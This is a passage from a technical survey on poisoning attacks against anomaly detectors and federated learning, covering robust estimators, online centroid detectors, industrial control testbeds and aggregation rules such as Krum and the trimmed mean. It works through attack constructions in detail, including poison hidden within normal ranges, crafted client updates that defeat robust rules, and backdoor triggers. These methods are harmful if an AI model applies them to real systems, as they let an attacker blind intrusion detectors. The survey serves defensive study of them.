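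Results also vary within one family of detectors. In their smart-meter study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed only the loss function. After training on clean data, the detector raised far more false alarms with the Cauchy loss than with weighted squared error, but no more with the weighted Huber loss, which is also robust. On the UNSW-NB15 network data, MRCD outperformed ordinary estimates after training on normal records, perhaps because those records still included unusual traffic that inflated the ordinary covariance.

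ANTIDOTE's loss in its own test can fairly be called "insignificant," but that result doesn't carry over to robust estimators in general. The loss depends less on Gaussian efficiency than on how much legitimate but unusual behavior a site has and how little weight the estimator gives it. ANTIDOTE's clean result also comes from the network where researchers had already determined how many components to keep. A stronger test would choose the number of components separately for each detector, set both thresholds to produce the same number of false alarms, and count missed floods over many ordinary weeks, including some with backups and outages.

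## Poison that looks normal: why robust estimators can still fail

A robust estimator gives full weight to poison within the normal range, because no single poisoned point looks wrong. The damage the poison can do depends on the share of the data the attacker controls. For the centre of a single feature, a short calculation gives the exact limit on this damage.

### Two distributions that no estimator can tell apart

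Suppose genuine readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is either 0 or δ. Call the two densities p₀ and p₁. If the mean is 0, the attacker adds poison wherever p₁ is higher than p₀, just enough to make up the difference. If the mean is δ, the attacker adds poison wherever p₀ is higher. The training data have the same density in both cases:

(1 − ε) max(p₀, p₁).

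This works if the attacker has enough poison to fill the gap. The area by which one curve exceeds the other is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal reading falls below *x*. Genuine readings make up 1 − ε of the data, so the largest gap the attacker can fill satisfies

(1 − ε)[2Φ(δ/2) − 1] = ε.

With ε = 0.1, Φ(δ/2) is 0.556 and δ is about 0.28. An estimator that receives the same data in both cases must give the same answer, so it is wrong by at least 0.14 in one of them. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the data would still follow the same distribution in both cases.

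The median's worst-case error equals this limit, and no other estimator of the centre can do better in this setting. At 10% contamination, if all the poison lies above the median, the median moves to the point with 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of the genuine readings below it, which is 0.14 above the true centre. The unavoidable error is 0.07 at 5% contamination, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%.

On the single link, where the standard deviation is 10, a 10% share of poison can make a true mean of 100 indistinguishable from one of 102.8. About 98% of the poison in this construction lies below the alarm threshold of 130, so deleting every reading that would raise an alarm removes almost none of it.

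### When the error reaches the alarm threshold

An error of 1.4 in the centre hardly affects the detection of a flood that raises a reading to 150. But the threshold also depends on the spread, and poison can push both estimates in the same direction. The table gives the alarm threshold on the single link when all the poison is at 115 and when it is all at 180. About 7% of genuine readings exceed 115.

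| Share of poison | Mean and standard deviation, poison at 115 | Mean and standard deviation, poison at 180 | Median and MAD, poison at either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 132 | 164 | 133 |
| 10% | 133 | 185 | 136 |
| 20% | 135 | 216 | 145 |

The robust threshold is the same for both, so the attacker can use readings that nobody would question without weakening the attack. Against such readings the classical pair is safer, but its advantage is small compared with what it loses when the poison is at 180. The robust detector still catches the flood at 150 in every row, but at 20% contamination it misses one at 140.

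Poison that resembles normal data must also move the model towards the attack that comes later. In the SWaT benchmark, the attack readings closest to normal did less damage at low poisoning rates than randomly chosen ones.

With the coordinate-wise median, these errors add up across *d* features to 0.14√*d* at 10% contamination, or 0.9 for 41 independent links and 2.8 for 400 features. The error grows because the median treats each feature separately. The overlap between two bell curves with independent features depends only on the distance between their centres, so the indistinguishability argument still gives 0.14 for any number of features. The spectral filter avoids most of the growth. Attackers in federated learning use small coordinated updates to exploit the same accumulation across coordinates.

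Whether the accumulated error hides an attack depends on the attack's direction. A flood that crosses three links benefits only from the error on those three, which is at most 0.24. Correlation can make the error worse. Suppose bytes sent and received have a correlation of 0.9 and 10% of the training data lies at (1.5, −1.5). Each value is ordinary by itself, and the two medians each move by 0.14, in opposite directions. But genuine data vary so little in that direction that the combined shift is 0.6 standard deviations. A method that estimates the covariance robustly could exclude these points, whose true Mahalanobis distance is 6.7.

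### A centre that moves with the data

These limits apply to one training set. A detector that keeps learning gives the attacker another opportunity, because poison it accepts today changes what it will accept tomorrow. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far poisoning can shift a detector that raises an alarm when an event is more than a fixed radius *r* from the mean of the last *n* accepted points.

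In Kloft and Laskov's model, the attacker knows the current mean and can add points but can't change existing ones. To make the detector accept a particular attack, the attacker does best by adding each point on the edge of the sphere, on the side facing that attack. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement *D*, the distance the centre has moved toward the attack, in units of *r*.

Nelson's figure of 19,000 poisoned points to move the centre three radii, starting from 1,000 clean ones, assumed that the detector never discards data. If the detector drops an old point for each new one, the displacement after *i* poisoned points is simply

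D = i/n,

and the same move takes 3,000. This holds exactly if each update removes a copy of the current mean, and on average if it removes a random point. Dropping the nearest neighbour of each new point might seem safer, since it keeps the stored data varied. In simulations, however, progress was still linear, and it became faster as the number of features grew. Kloft and Laskov then attacked this version with 20 real exploits, using 250 web requests as training data. The attacker never had to replace more than about 35% of them.

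All of this assumes that the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that a share ε of new points is poison and the rest are honest. A poisoned point moves the centre forward by 1/*n*. An honest point moves it back by D/*n* on average, because honest points still centre on the original mean. Progress stops when the two balance:

ε = (1 − ε)D, so D = ε/(1 − ε).

This is the ratio of poisoned to honest points. With 10% of the traffic, the attacker can expect to move the centre by at most 0.11 radii, even if the attack continues forever. With 20% the limit is 0.25, and with half it is a full radius. Random variation around the expected value becomes negligible when *n* is large. Turning the formula round gives the critical share for an attack that needs a displacement of D*:

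ε = D*/(1 + D*).

An attacker with a smaller share will not reach the target by persistence alone.

The balance has a gap, because a centre that has moved may leave some honest points outside the sphere. If the detector rejects those points, they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a cap α on the false-positive rate. When the rate exceeds the cap, the system restores a safe earlier model and stops learning. The displacement is then at most

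[ε + α(1 − ε)] / [(1 − ε)(1 − α)].

With 10% of the traffic and a cap of 0.5%, this comes to 0.117, barely above 0.111. A looser cap of 2.5% raises it to 0.140.

### Twenty exploits against a web server

To test these limits in practice, Kloft and Laskov recorded 2,950 normal web requests at a German research institute and generated 69 attacks of 20 types with Metasploit, a standard security-testing tool. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, trained on 1,000 requests, and set the radius to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

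All 20 types of attack lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the boundary, so their critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of the whole attack for one exploit with a predicted critical share of 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, as the theory predicted.

Supplying 15% of a busy site's requests is expensive and easy to notice, but on a quiet server it might take only one machine. Kloft and Laskov (2012) concluded in the journal version that external constraints can make poisoning "arbitrarily difficult". The formula supports this, but the constraint has to come from outside the detector, because nothing in the detector keeps the attacker's share below 5%.

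Their detector uses an ordinary mean. A robust centre such as the median should do better, though it can't eliminate the damage. With a single normally distributed feature and a radius of three standard deviations, an attacker with 10% of the data can eventually move the mean by 0.33 standard deviations but the median by only 0.14.

The advantage is much larger if the detector also refits its spread. Suppose the single-link detector retrains weekly and the attacker always places a fixed share of the readings right at the current threshold. With the mean and standard deviation, a 5% share raises the threshold from 130 to about 142, where it levels off, but with a 10% share the threshold never stops rising. This follows from the masking limit for a tight clump, whose squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε. At 10% contamination that limit is 9,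 so the clump is never more than three standard deviations from the mean, wherever the attacker puts it. With the median and the MAD, the threshold levels off at about 133 for the 5% share and 136 for the 10% share, as in the earlier table. Robust estimation therefore defends against gradual poisoning, provided something else limits the attacker's share.

### Small changes to every reading

A limit on the share of poisoned points gives little protection if the attacker can slightly alter every point. Li, Lai and Cui (2019) studied this case for ordinary PCA in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*. Their adversary sees the whole data matrix and may change every entry, but the square root of the sum of the squared changes must not exceed a budget η.

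Let σₖ be the *k*th largest singular value of the data matrix, which is proportional to the standard deviation along the *k*th principal direction. If the detector keeps *k* directions, the adversary can turn the learned subspace by a full 90 degrees once

η ≥ (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)/√2.

The best attack weakens the last direction that PCA keeps and strengthens the first one it leaves out, by equal amounts, until they swap places. The size of the change needed depends only on the gap between these two. The influence function also shows that PCA is vulnerable when directions have nearly equal variance, but it describes only small changes, while this result is exact for changes of any size.

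For 41 standardized links with a standard deviation of 3 along the fourth principal direction and 2 along the fifth, swapping the two directions requires a typical change of only about 0.11 standard deviations per link count. No interval has to look unusual, and an estimator that discounts a minority of bad intervals has no clean majority to rely on.

A turn of 90 degrees is less severe than it sounds, because it refers only to the largest angle between the old and new subspaces, and the other *k* − 1 directions can stay where they were. The angle also measures general damage, but an attacker who wants to hide a particular flood needs the subspace to tilt towards that flood. An attacker who can only add traffic along one flow also has far less freedom than the adversary in this theorem.

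Li and colleagues tested the attack on random matrices and on a model that predicts the octane rating of gasoline from its spectrum. The optimal changes rotated the subspace further than the best of 100,000 random changes of the same size, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply at the predicted budget. They did not test robust PCA or an anomaly detector, and they left defenses to future work.

### Poisoning at the pace of honest change

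Kravchik and colleagues cite an industrial testbed that changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. A detector must adapt to such changes, but an attacker can imitate them. If new customers would raise traffic by 2% a week, an attacker who adds 2% a week to the same links produces the same counts, and no statistic computed from those counts can distinguish the attack from real growth. The multi-week ANTIDOTE experiment encountered this problem on its slowest schedules.

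The industrial case is harder still because one compromised sensor may be the only source of a measurement. The attacker then controls all of that sensor's readings, although the other columns of the data remain genuine. In Kravchik and colleagues' SWaT tests, attacks that changed a water level gradually were the easiest to hide at the default threshold, needing only one or two poisoned sequences. The detector's error on these attacks was small even before any poisoning.

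Recorded data can't show how a working plant would react to false readings. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the attack on a simulated chemical plant with 20 automatic controllers. The attacker wanted to force a shutdown without alerting the operators. But the poison itself also disturbed the plant, and could shut it down too early or change other sensors' readings enough to raise an alarm. To avoid this, the simulated attacker needed two more models, one to predict how the plant would respond and one to predict shutdowns, both trained on many runs of the simulator.

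With that help, poisoning succeeded for all four planned attacks after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. The detector's alerts fell to zero for three of the attacks and from 349 to 71 for the fourth, where the remaining alerts all came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. This is strong evidence that feedback control doesn't rule out gradual poisoning. It also suggests that a real attack would take detailed knowledge of the plant and a good simulator, which may limit it to well-funded groups.

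The attacker's knowledge of the detector mattered as well. When Kravchik and colleagues designed poison for an autoencoder and used it on a convolutional network, it failed in all 70 configurations. It did reduce the second network's error on the planned attack by about as much as the autoencoder's, just not by enough to hide it. Changing only the training algorithm gave much weaker protection. The published results list 16 settings in which the poison worked on the original detector, and in 13 and 9 of these it also worked under the two alternative algorithms. (The paper gives these as 40% and 28%, apparently because it divides by 32.)

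None of these industrial detectors used a robust estimator, so we can't tell from the studies how much one would have helped. There is little other evidence. In their 2022 survey, Yuan and Wu list only two studies of poisoning attacks on anomaly detectors, one of them by Kloft and Laskov, although the list omits ANTIDOTE.

### Capping each source's share

Given these bounds, defenders can try to keep ε small by limiting how much of the training data comes from any one customer, address or device. With a cap of 1% per source, the easiest exploit in the web-server test would take at least six sources and the hardest at least 16. The cap would stop an attacker with a single machine, but not one who rents a botnet.

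Kloft and Laskov simulated attackers with fixed shares of traffic, which tests the bound but not a mechanism for enforcing it. They also warn that limiting traffic is too passive to be sufficient protection on its own. If one honest customer produces a third of the traffic, a cap makes the model underweight that customer's behaviour, and the model may raise false alarms on it. A cap can't be applied when a detector receives only link totals or a tank has only one level sensor. Extra sensors help with faults, but Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to compromise all the sensors at one location, especially if they share a supplier.

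### Checking against trusted data

An operator can also keep some data that the attacker could not have touched and test each new model on it before use. The false-alarm cap works this way in the web-server experiment, where Kloft and Laskov measured the rate on 500 requests held back from training. The check is noisy because the sample is small. With a cap of 0.5%, learning stops at the third false alarm. A healthy model with a true rate of 0.1% fails the check about 1.4% of the time, while one whose true rate has risen to 0.5% passes slightly more than half the time.

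A larger sample would fix the noise, but a check that counts only false alarms could still miss poisoning. The radius in that model never changes, so moving the sphere towards an attack leaves legitimate points outside it on the other side and causes false alarms. When retraining also widens the boundary, false alarms can become rarer, as they did in Bhargava's one-class SVM tests and in the smart-meter study. Kravchik and colleagues required their poison to cause no alarms on clean validation data, so every successful attack in their study would have passed a check that counted only false alarms.

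A better reference set would include real or simulated attacks, so that the operator could see whether the new model still detects them. The operator could also compare the new centre or subspace with one fitted to the trusted data. These experiments included neither check. Drift is a problem for both checks, as it is for the detector, because a reference set from last year will eventually no longer match legitimate traffic, and someone has to decide whether to update it.

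### Retraining more slowly

Kloft and Laskov suggest a larger window as a compromise, because each poisoned point then moves the centre less. But the limit ε/(1 − ε) doesn't depend on the window size *n*, so an attacker with a fixed share of the traffic can still move the centre just as far, only more slowly. An attacker with 20% of the traffic needs about 1.6 windows of data to move the centre by 0.18 radii, which takes about 11 days with a one-week window and more than six weeks with a four-week window.

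The delay can still help, because it gives people time to notice the attack and because natural changes in the process may undo some of the poison. In their tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues often needed several times as much poison as there was original training data, which they saw as a practical obstacle for attackers. However, they did not test retraining less often as a defense, and retraining less often leaves the operator with an outdated model between updates.

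### Combining detectors

Kravchik and colleagues tested a pair of autoencoders, one for short sequences of readings and one for longer ones, either of which could raise the alarm. These are the numbers of poisoned sequences the attacker needed on artificial signals.

| Detector | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short sequences | 5 | 8 |
| Long sequences | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

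For the larger attack, 62 sequences is about six times the amount of original training data. The pair was much harder to poison than either detector alone, but the attack still succeeded. The test covered one pair and two attack sizes, and did not include recorded plant data.

Combining two architectures might protect better than combining two sequence lengths, because poison designed for the autoencoder never worked against the convolutional network, while poison designed for short sequences usually also worked on longer ones. But the attacker in the architecture test didn't know about the second network. An adaptive attacker would design poison for both at once, as the simulated attacker did with the pair of autoencoders.

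Using longer sequences in a single detector also made poisoning harder on SWaT, with a smaller loss in detection performance. The average F1 score for detecting attacks fell only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. Lowering the alarm threshold is the simplest of these measures to try, because the operator can use ordinary traffic to find out how far to lower it before false alarms become a problem.

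## The same estimators in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train one model together without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to the parties, called clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and sends back an update, which lists its changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round. Google trains its phone keyboard to predict the next word this way (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021, *Back to the Drawing Board*). Companies that can't share traffic logs could train a common intrusion detector the same way.

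A Byzantine client may send the server anything, either because it is faulty or because an attacker controls it. One such client can make the average of *n* updates equal any vector U by sending *n*U minus the sum of the other updates. The average therefore has a breakdown point of 1/*n*, as it does with *n* traffic readings. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every fixed weighted sum has the same weakness.

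### From poisoned records to poisoned updates

In federated learning, the contamination fraction is the share of client updates that are poisoned, rather than the share of traffic records. An attacker who takes over one client in twenty contaminates 5% of the updates, however many records that client holds. But an attacker who sends chaff to every client's network slightly contaminates every update without controlling any client, so a robust rule has no majority of clean updates to rely on.

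The data in federated learning also have far more features than observations. A backbone detector might train on 1,008 intervals of 41 link counts, while a server might receive 51 updates with a million parameters each. The minimum covariance determinant can't work on these updates, because it needs more observations than features. The usual rules instead either compare whole updates by distance or treat each parameter separately. The server also repeats the estimation in every round, so small errors can accumulate.

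### Rules that replace the average

A simple rule picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two malicious clients can defeat it. One sends an update extreme enough to drag the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends that average, which always has the smallest total. Searching for the most compact group of *n* − *f* updates, where *f* is the number of malicious clients, would be safer. This search resembles the minimum covariance determinant and is just as impractical to compute exactly.

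Their rule, Krum, is a compromise:

1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest of these distances to get a score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

The guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so up to two of seven clients can be malicious. It also requires the true gradient (the direction that would reduce the model's error fastest) to be longer than η*s*, where *s* is the typical distance between an honest update and that gradient, and η depends on *n* and *f*. For two malicious clients out of seven, η is 7.3. Gradients shrink as training nears its goal, so the guarantee stops holding towards the end. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyzes a slightly different version of Krum that tolerates any malicious minority. With two malicious clients out of seven, this version's squared error is at most ten times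 the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the server aggregates each parameter separately, using either the median of the clients' values or a trimmed mean that drops a fraction β of them from each end. The median tolerates any malicious minority, while the trimmed mean needs β to be at least the fraction of clients that are malicious.

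For a share α of malicious clients among *m*, with *n* records each, the trimmed mean has an error of order

α/√n + 1/√(nm).

For strongly convex problems, which have a single well-defined minimum, no method can do better. The median adds a term of 1/*n*. With 100 clients, 100 records each and 10% of the clients malicious, all three terms equal 0.01, ignoring constants. The term for malicious clients, α/√*n*, shrinks as clients collect more data, because honest updates then vary less. This assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

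These formulas leave out the number of parameters, *d*. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), coordinate-wise rules can have an error √*d* times the best possible if the analysis assumes only that the covariance is bounded. With a million parameters, √*d* is 1,000.

The geometric median is the spatial median applied to updates. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) divides the updates into batches, averages each batch and takes the geometric median of the averages. Each malicious client can spoil one batch, so there must be more than twice as many batches as malicious clients. With enough batches, the method works even if just under half of the clients are malicious. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) computes the geometric median with a smoothed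 version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly averages the updates, giving less weight to those further from the current estimate.

Krum and the trimmed mean again run into the problem that the defender doesn't know ε. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that both need the number of malicious clients as a setting, and that all of these rules need one party to see every update.

### What the founding papers cite

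Most of these rules are explicitly based on robust statistics. Yin and colleagues cite Huber and build on the median-of-means method, which splits data into groups, computes an estimate from each and takes the median. They explain that they can't apply M-estimators directly because those need all the data in one place. Chen and colleagues cite the statistical literature on the geometric median.

Krum comes from distributed computing, which studies how machines can cooperate when some of them are faulty. Blanchard and colleagues cite the Byzantine generals problem and work on approximate agreement. They compare part of their proof to the way a median works, but they cite neither robust-statistics texts nor ANTIDOTE.

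Some later papers on federated learning cite ANTIDOTE. One is *FLTrust* (2020), in which the server weights each update by its similarity to one the server computes from a small trusted data set. Another is *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023). These citations show that later researchers knew of the work on anomaly detectors, but not that the aggregation rules came from it.

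### Seven clients, two of them malicious

Suppose a model has two parameters and five honest clients send the updates (1.1, 2.0), (1.4, 1.7), (0.6, 2.2), (1.0, 2.4) and (0.9, 1.7). These updates average (1.0, 2.0). In an obvious attack, two more clients each send (−9, −8). In a subtle attack, they each send (0.7, 1.7), about one standard deviation below the honest average in each parameter. The errors in the table are distances from (1.0, 2.0), and the trimmed mean drops two values at each end.

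| Rule | Result, obvious attack | Error | Result, subtle attack | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (−1.86, −0.86) | 4.04 | (0.91, 1.91) | 0.12 |
| Median | (0.90, 1.70) | 0.32 | (0.90, 1.70) | 0.32 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.83, 1.80) | 0.26 | (0.87, 1.80) | 0.24 |
| Geometric median | (0.89, 1.78) | 0.25 | (0.87, 1.83) | 0.22 |
| Krum | (1.10, 2.00) | 0.10 | (0.90, 1.70) | 0.32 |

The obvious attack reverses the direction of the plain average, while every robust rule stays close to the honest average. The subtle attack damages the two medians and the trimmed mean about as much as the obvious one does, and it damages Krum more. Under the subtle attack, the plain average is the most accurate rule in the table.

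Krum adds up three distances for each client here, since *n* − *f* − 2 = 3. Under the subtle attack, it selects the honest client closest to the malicious pair, because the pair's identical updates count as near neighbours of that client.

With many parameters, Krum can select a malicious update. Suppose the parameters vary independently and an honest update lies at a typical squared distance V from the honest mean. Two honest updates are then about 2V apart in squared distance. If both malicious clients send the honest mean shifted by *z* standard deviations in every parameter, their updates are identical and lie at squared distance (1 + *z*²)V from each honest update. A malicious update scores 2(1 + *z*²)V. An honest update scores 6V if *z* is at least 1, and 2V more than a malicious one if *z* is smaller. Krum therefore chooses a malicious update whenever *z* is below about 1.4.

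### Attacks within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this weakness into a practical attack. The malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from the updates they would have sent if they were honest, so they don't need to see other clients' updates. They then all send the mean shifted by *z* standard deviations.

The attackers choose *z* by counting how many honest clients they need to form a majority. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, they need two more, so they pick a shift that about two honest clients in 50 would exceed by chance. This gives a *z* of 1.75 and makes the malicious value likely to be the median.

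Baruch and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious and using a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the classifier reached 59.6% accuracy. Under attack, accuracy fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan (which combines Krum with trimming) and 66% with Krum. These must be relative falls, since a fall of 66 points would take accuracy below zero. Even with only 5% of clients malicious, accuracy with Krum fell by a third.

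The shift was larger than the half a standard deviation or so that their own formula gives for so few malicious clients. The attack can evidently work without controlling the median.

The same method can plant a backdoor. With 24% of clients malicious and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the classifier mislabelled more than 80% of images carrying a trigger pattern under each robust rule, but only 7% under averaging. Averaging is still unsafe, because a single client can ruin the result with an extreme update. In another test, with larger shifts on handwritten digits, the backdoor also worked every time under averaging.

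According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), updates that look plausible but bias the result are still a challenge for robust rules.

### Clipping with memory

A shift that is undetectable in one round adds up if the attacker repeats it, whereas honest noise points in a different direction each time. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that any rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds leaves an error that remains however long training continues. Such rules include Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean.

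Their defense has two parts. In the first, called worker momentum, each honest client sends a running average of its gradients:

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.

With β = 0.9 and independent noise in each round, the spread of the honest messages shrinks to about 23% of its former size, and the largest constant shift an attacker can hide among them shrinks in proportion.

The server combines the messages by centered clipping. It subtracts the previous round's result *v* from each message, shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to length τ, and moves *v* by the average of all the differences after clipping. With τ = 0.5, two malicious clients out of seven can contribute at most 2 × 0.5/7, or about 0.14, to the move. If the server repeats the step until *v* stops changing, the result solves a multidimensional version of Huber's equation, which caps the influence of distant points at a constant.

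On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them running Baruch's attack, clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without an attack. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee, which applies only when at most 10% of clients are malicious. At 10%, it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the constants.

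The defense also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If attackers can return under new identities, their past messages don't help the server. A phone that takes part in training once a month also has little recent history to average.

### When honest clients differ

Momentum averages out noise but not lasting differences between clients. A hospital and a university have different normal traffic, so their updates will differ however much data they collect. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that such variation among honest clients already approaches the level at which coordinate-wise rules start to filter, which leaves little margin for catching attacks.

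Robust rules can then fail without an attacker. If slightly more than half of the clients send +1 and the others send −1, the average is close to zero but the median is +1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect on handwritten digits divided unevenly among clients. They also designed an attack, called mimic, in which every malicious client copies the same honest client. This gives that client's data far too much weight, and no test on a single update can detect the copies.

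Their remedy is bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which resemble each other more than the original updates do. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with buckets of two. The tests without an attack used 20 clients and data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The tests of the mimic attack used 25 clients, five of them malicious.

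| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Without an attack, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians mostly learned the common digits and ignored the rare ones, much as a robust detector rejects a weekly backup. Bucketing recovered most of the lost accuracy for the two medians but less than half for Krum. Under the mimic attack, bucketing made the geometric median almost as accurate as the average, but Krum remained much less accurate.

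One malicious client corrupts its whole bucket, so buckets of two can double the contaminated share. Seven clients make four buckets, and random assignment puts two malicious clients in different buckets six times out of seven. Half of the buckets are then corrupted, and the aggregation rule has no honest majority. Bucketing therefore suits federations with many clients and few attackers.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some error is unavoidable. If a share δ of the clients is malicious and the squared distance between honest gradients and their average is typically ζ², no method can guarantee an error below the order of δζ². The reasoning resembles that behind the indistinguishability bound for poison that looks normal. The server can't tell whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from an honest client with rare data.

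If a model is large enough to fit every client's data at once, honest gradients all shrink to zero as training succeeds, so the differences between them shrink too. A malicious update that stays large then stands out. Whether one detector can fit the normal traffic of a hospital and a university equally well is an empirical question.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks by 20% of clients unrealistic. With roughly one billion installations of the keyboard, even a quarter of clients would mean 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons the data on a device, and 0.01% for one who takes over the device and writes the updates. They based these limits on surveys and discussions with federated learning specialists. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

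They conclude that federated learning is "highly robust" even with plain averaging. The results for poisoned data support this, since accuracy fell by at most two points on three data sets. But crafted updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, 9 on shopping records and 10 on handwritten characters, and a company would be unlikely to ignore a ten-point loss.

Their case for simple defenses is stronger. With 1% of clients malicious, attacks lowered accuracy under the robust rules by less than one point in most settings. Norm bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a set length, protected the model as effectively as more elaborate rules did. It also did not reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data, which was 86.6% with averaging, norm bounding or a trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median and 46.9% with Krum.

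The argument carries over poorly to a shared intrusion detector. In a federation of ten companies, a single compromised member is 10% of the total, not 0.01%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider crafted updates unlikely in small federations because the members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, but companies buy intrusion detectors because well-maintained networks still get breached. The study also measures overall accuracy, while an attacker may only need the detector to miss one kind of intrusion.

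### Federated intrusion detection

In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) tested a small federation of this kind on CICIDS2017, a collection of simulated attacks and ordinary traffic. Each of three clients trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on labelled connections, and the mix of attacks differed between clients. The server pooled all 300 trees and combined their votes. One client was malicious and reversed some of its training labels.

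| Labels reversed | Accuracy of the pooled forest | Accuracy of the malicious client's forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The pooled forest hardly changed because 200 uncorrupted trees outvoted 100 corrupted ones. This is evidence for voting, but it doesn't test Krum or the median, which Muallem and colleagues leave to future work. They also ran the experiment only once.

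The last row is puzzling. If a client reverses 60% of its labels at random, most of its labels are wrong, and its forest should score well below 50%. The program may have changed fewer labels than the description implies. Accuracy can also be high here even when detection is poor. Attacks make up about a fifth of CICIDS2017, so a detector that missed every attack could still score about 80%.

Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server could identify a malicious client by the poor accuracy of its forest. The server would need a trusted, labelled test set to measure that accuracy. This check should catch a client that corrupts 40% of its labels, but it would probably miss one that relabels a single rare type of attack as normal, because that client's forest would lose almost no accuracy.

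They also describe work by Yang and colleagues, who used trust scores to weight clients on the same data set. The scores raised accuracy under attack from 84.3% to 97.1%, but all the clients had similar data, which makes a malicious one easier to recognize. Kamiguchi and Nishio's method deals with infected devices behind honest gateways, not with malicious clients.

Small federations also limit the choice of rule. With three clients, one of them malicious, Krum would have no distances to add up for any client, so every score would be the same. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) examines four clients, where Krum can select an update but its guarantee doesn't cover even one malicious client. With four clients, the median and the 25% trimmed mean are identical, since both average the two middle values.

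Computing power may also be a constraint. Most robust rules assume a powerful central server, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), which concerns threat reports shared between connected devices in critical infrastructure. Krum compares every pair of updates, so doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples its work. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean require less computation.
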